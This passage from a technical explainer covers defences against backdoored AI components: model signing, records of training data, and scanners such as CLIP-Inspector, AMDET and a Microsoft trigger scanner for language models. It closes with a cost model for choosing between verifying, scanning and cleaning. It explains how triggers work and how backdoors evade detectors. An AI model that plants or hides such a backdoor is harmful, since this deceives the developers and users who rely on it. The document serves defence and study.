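Since cleaning may fail, a developer has good reason to check a component before building on it. The available tools answer different questions:

| Question | Tools | What can still be wrong after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Hashes and digital signatures | The publisher's own version may have a backdoor |
| What went into it? | Model cards and AI bills of materials | The record may be false or incomplete, or a listed source may contain poison |
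| Does it misbehave? | Behavioural tests, trigger inversion and weight scanning | The test may miss the trigger |

### Signed model files

A model usually consists of several files, including its weights, settings and tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together. As with a signed dataset, the publisher signs a list of the files' hashes. The user's software checks the signature and recomputes the hashes, and the check fails if any listed file has changed.

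The publisher can sign the model with an ordinary key or certificate, or through Sigstore, which ties the signature to an online identity instead of a key the publisher has to store. To verify a Sigstore signature, the user has to state whose signature they expect and which identity provider vouches for that person, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. An attacker can sign a backdoored model under their own name, and the check will pass for anyone who expects that name.

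NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. It also advises users to verify the files again just before loading them.

None of these steps runs the model, so a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, just as it doesn't for a dataset. The signer may have planted one or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature.

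Signing would still stop an obvious version of the encoder attack. Liu and Zhang's attacker alters a public encoder and publishes the result. If the original publisher had signed the encoder, an altered copy passed off as the original would fail the signature check.

### Records of what went into a model

A model card describes how the publisher trained and tested a model. CoSAI recommends attaching signed claims to the model, such as which data the publisher used or how the model scored on a test. The signature prevents anyone else from secretly changing a claim, but the claim can still be false, so users still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

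As with datasets, records help most after someone finds a problem. If an image encoder turns out to have a backdoor, an AI bill of materials lets a developer find every system that uses it, such as both sizes of LLaVA. A defender can also check the record of the base model to see which original weights to use with OrthoPurify or ProtoPurify. This works only if everyone who modifies and republishes a model passes the record on, as CoSAI says they should.

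### Scanning for backdoors

Malware scanners are no better than ordinary performance tests at finding backdoors. They look for harmful code that can run as soon as someone loads a model file, whereas a learned backdoor is only a pattern in the model's weights.

The broadest evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, compare its two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion takes more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

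Detectors often failed when researchers moved them to a new domain, such as from images to text. Models also developed "natural" backdoors by learning shortcuts from clean data, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. The report describes complete backdoor removal as an unsolved problem and recommends several layers of protection, including provenance checks and monitoring during use.

#### CLIP-Inspector

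CLIP-Inspector applies trigger inversion to prompt-tuned CLIP models. For each class, it searches for one faint pattern that makes the model assign 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled images to that class. The search rewards a large gap between that class's score and the next highest. It then gives each class $c$ an anomaly score:

$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

Here $z_{\text{ASR}}$ is how many standard deviations the pattern's attack success rate (ASR) lies above the average for all classes, and $z_{\text{loss}}$ is the same for the search's loss. A backdoored class should have a high ASR and a low loss. The method standardises the scores again and flags the model if any class's score is at least 2 standard deviations above the average.

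Jindal and colleagues tested the detector on 50 models, 40 of them backdoored. It missed two backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100 GPU, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

The cut-off of 2 looks low for so many classes. If a clean model's scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. The clean models in the test evidently had less extreme scores, but others might not. Jindal and colleagues recommend adjusting the cut-off with a few known clean and backdoored models.

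CLIP-Inspector was also tested against an attacker who trains the model to ignore patterns that only resemble the trigger. This training weakened the backdoor, and CLIP-Inspector still detected it reliably. The method also found backdoors in CLIP's image encoder in a small test with three trigger patterns. However, the defender has to supply a list of possible target classes, and the lists used in the tests always included the real target.

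#### Text encoders

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present AMDET in *Assimilation Matters*. It detects text triggers in CLIP and similar models. They found that a trigger word draws most of the encoder's attention, which makes the representations of all the text's tokens very similar. AMDET searches for an artificial token that has this effect and also moves the output away from that of a reference model, which the defender has to assume is clean.

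The search also found such tokens in OpenAI's CLIP, which nobody had deliberately backdoored. To separate natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET examines how the loss changes around the token. The loss forms a smooth bowl in backdoored models and an irregular shape in clean ones.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models. It detected 88.9% of the backdoored models, and 91.9% of the models it flagged were backdoored. If the clean and backdoored models were evenly divided among the tests, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP models and none of the clean SigLIP models. All the clean models were fine-tuned on the same set of captions, so these rates may not hold for models fine-tuned in other ways.

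#### Language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner for language models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner uses this by prompting the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model reproduce some of those examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests how the model responds to each one.

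A real trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the model's output much more predictable. Parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that words close to the trigger in meaning or spelling also often activated backdoors in LoRAs for image generators.

The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs no training or gradients and was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on multimodal models.

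Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea that a model leaks its poisoned training data, but not Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model differently. Even when they already knew what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct triggers based on meaning only for toy backdoors, not in more realistic settings.

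The TrojAI report says that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, partly because attackers can use abstract ideas or the context of a conversation as triggers. Given Microsoft's results, that judgement is too sweeping for triggers that are fixed phrases, but it fits the evidence on triggers based on meaning.

#### How far to trust the error rates

The table compares the three detectors. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, given the number of clean models tested.

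| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 39% |
| AMDET | 88.9% of 1,800 | About 9% of 1,800 | 10% |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |

Microsoft's perfect record on 13 clean models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. These limits also hold only if the clean models tested resemble the ones people download.

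The share of backdoors a detector catches depends on which attacks it is tested against. DECREE, an established detector for image encoders, caught an older attack in every case Liu and Zhang tried, but it classified their own backdoored encoders as clean. The cryptographic constructions described earlier show that some backdoors can evade any practical detector.

A developer also has to scan each component separately. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a "multimodal" benchmark, but it tests image, text and audio models one at a time rather than as parts of one system. If five clean components each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the developer has a 41% chance of getting at least one.

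### Whether to verify, scan or clean

The best policy depends on how likely a backdoor is and how much each step costs. Suppose a team wants to use a CLIP model that has a probability $p$ of containing a backdoor, and that using a backdoored model would cost the team $L$ on average. The expected costs of three policies are:

- Use the model as it is: $pL$
- Clean it by default: $C + prL$
- Scan it, and clean it only after an alarm: $s + [pd + (1-p)f]\,C + p\,[1-d(1-r)]\,L$

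Here $C$ is the cost of cleaning, $r$ is the chance that cleaning fails to remove the backdoor, and $s$ is the cost of a scan. The detector catches a share $d$ of backdoors and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models.

For this example, $d$ is 95% and $f$ is 10%, as in the CLIP-Inspector tests. Cleaning costs $50,000, made up of the $42,000 estimated earlier for checking 250,000 image-caption pairs and $8,000 for engineering and lost accuracy. The other values are assumptions: a scan costs $500, cleaning fails 20% of the time, and a backdoor costs $1 million.

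| Probability of a backdoor | Use as it is | Clean by default | Scan, then clean after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2,000 | $50,400 | $6,065 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $52,000 | $8,325 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $70,000 | $33,750 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $170,000 | $175,000 |

Cleaning by default is cheaper than scanning first only when the probability that the model has a backdoor is above about 54%, and nobody should use a model that suspicious. At 1%, scanning is slightly cheaper than using the model as it is, although only about one in 11 alarms is real. If the detector caught only half of the backdoors, scanning would cost $11,700 and would no longer be the cheaper of the two.

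Checking the signature first can save much more. Suppose the probability of a backdoor is 1%, and four-fifths of this risk comes from tampering after the model's release. A signature check that takes $100 of staff time reduces the probability to 0.2%. The expected cost of using the model without a scan is then $2,100. Adding a scan and cleaning after every alarm would raise it to about $6,200, because almost every alarm would be false.

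The scan becomes worthwhile again if the team switches to another verified model after an alarm. If switching costs $5,000 and the replacement has the same 0.2% risk, the total is about $1,400. So the cheapest policy in this example is to verify the signature, scan the model and replace it if there is an alarm. Without a signed original or a suitable replacement, the team loses most of these savings.

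A team that has to keep a flagged model may be able to clean it for much less than $50,000 if the detector has reconstructed a working trigger. Jindal and colleagues added the triggers CLIP-Inspector had reconstructed to a small set of correctly labelled images and fine-tuned the prompt-tuned models on them. The average attack success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 81%.
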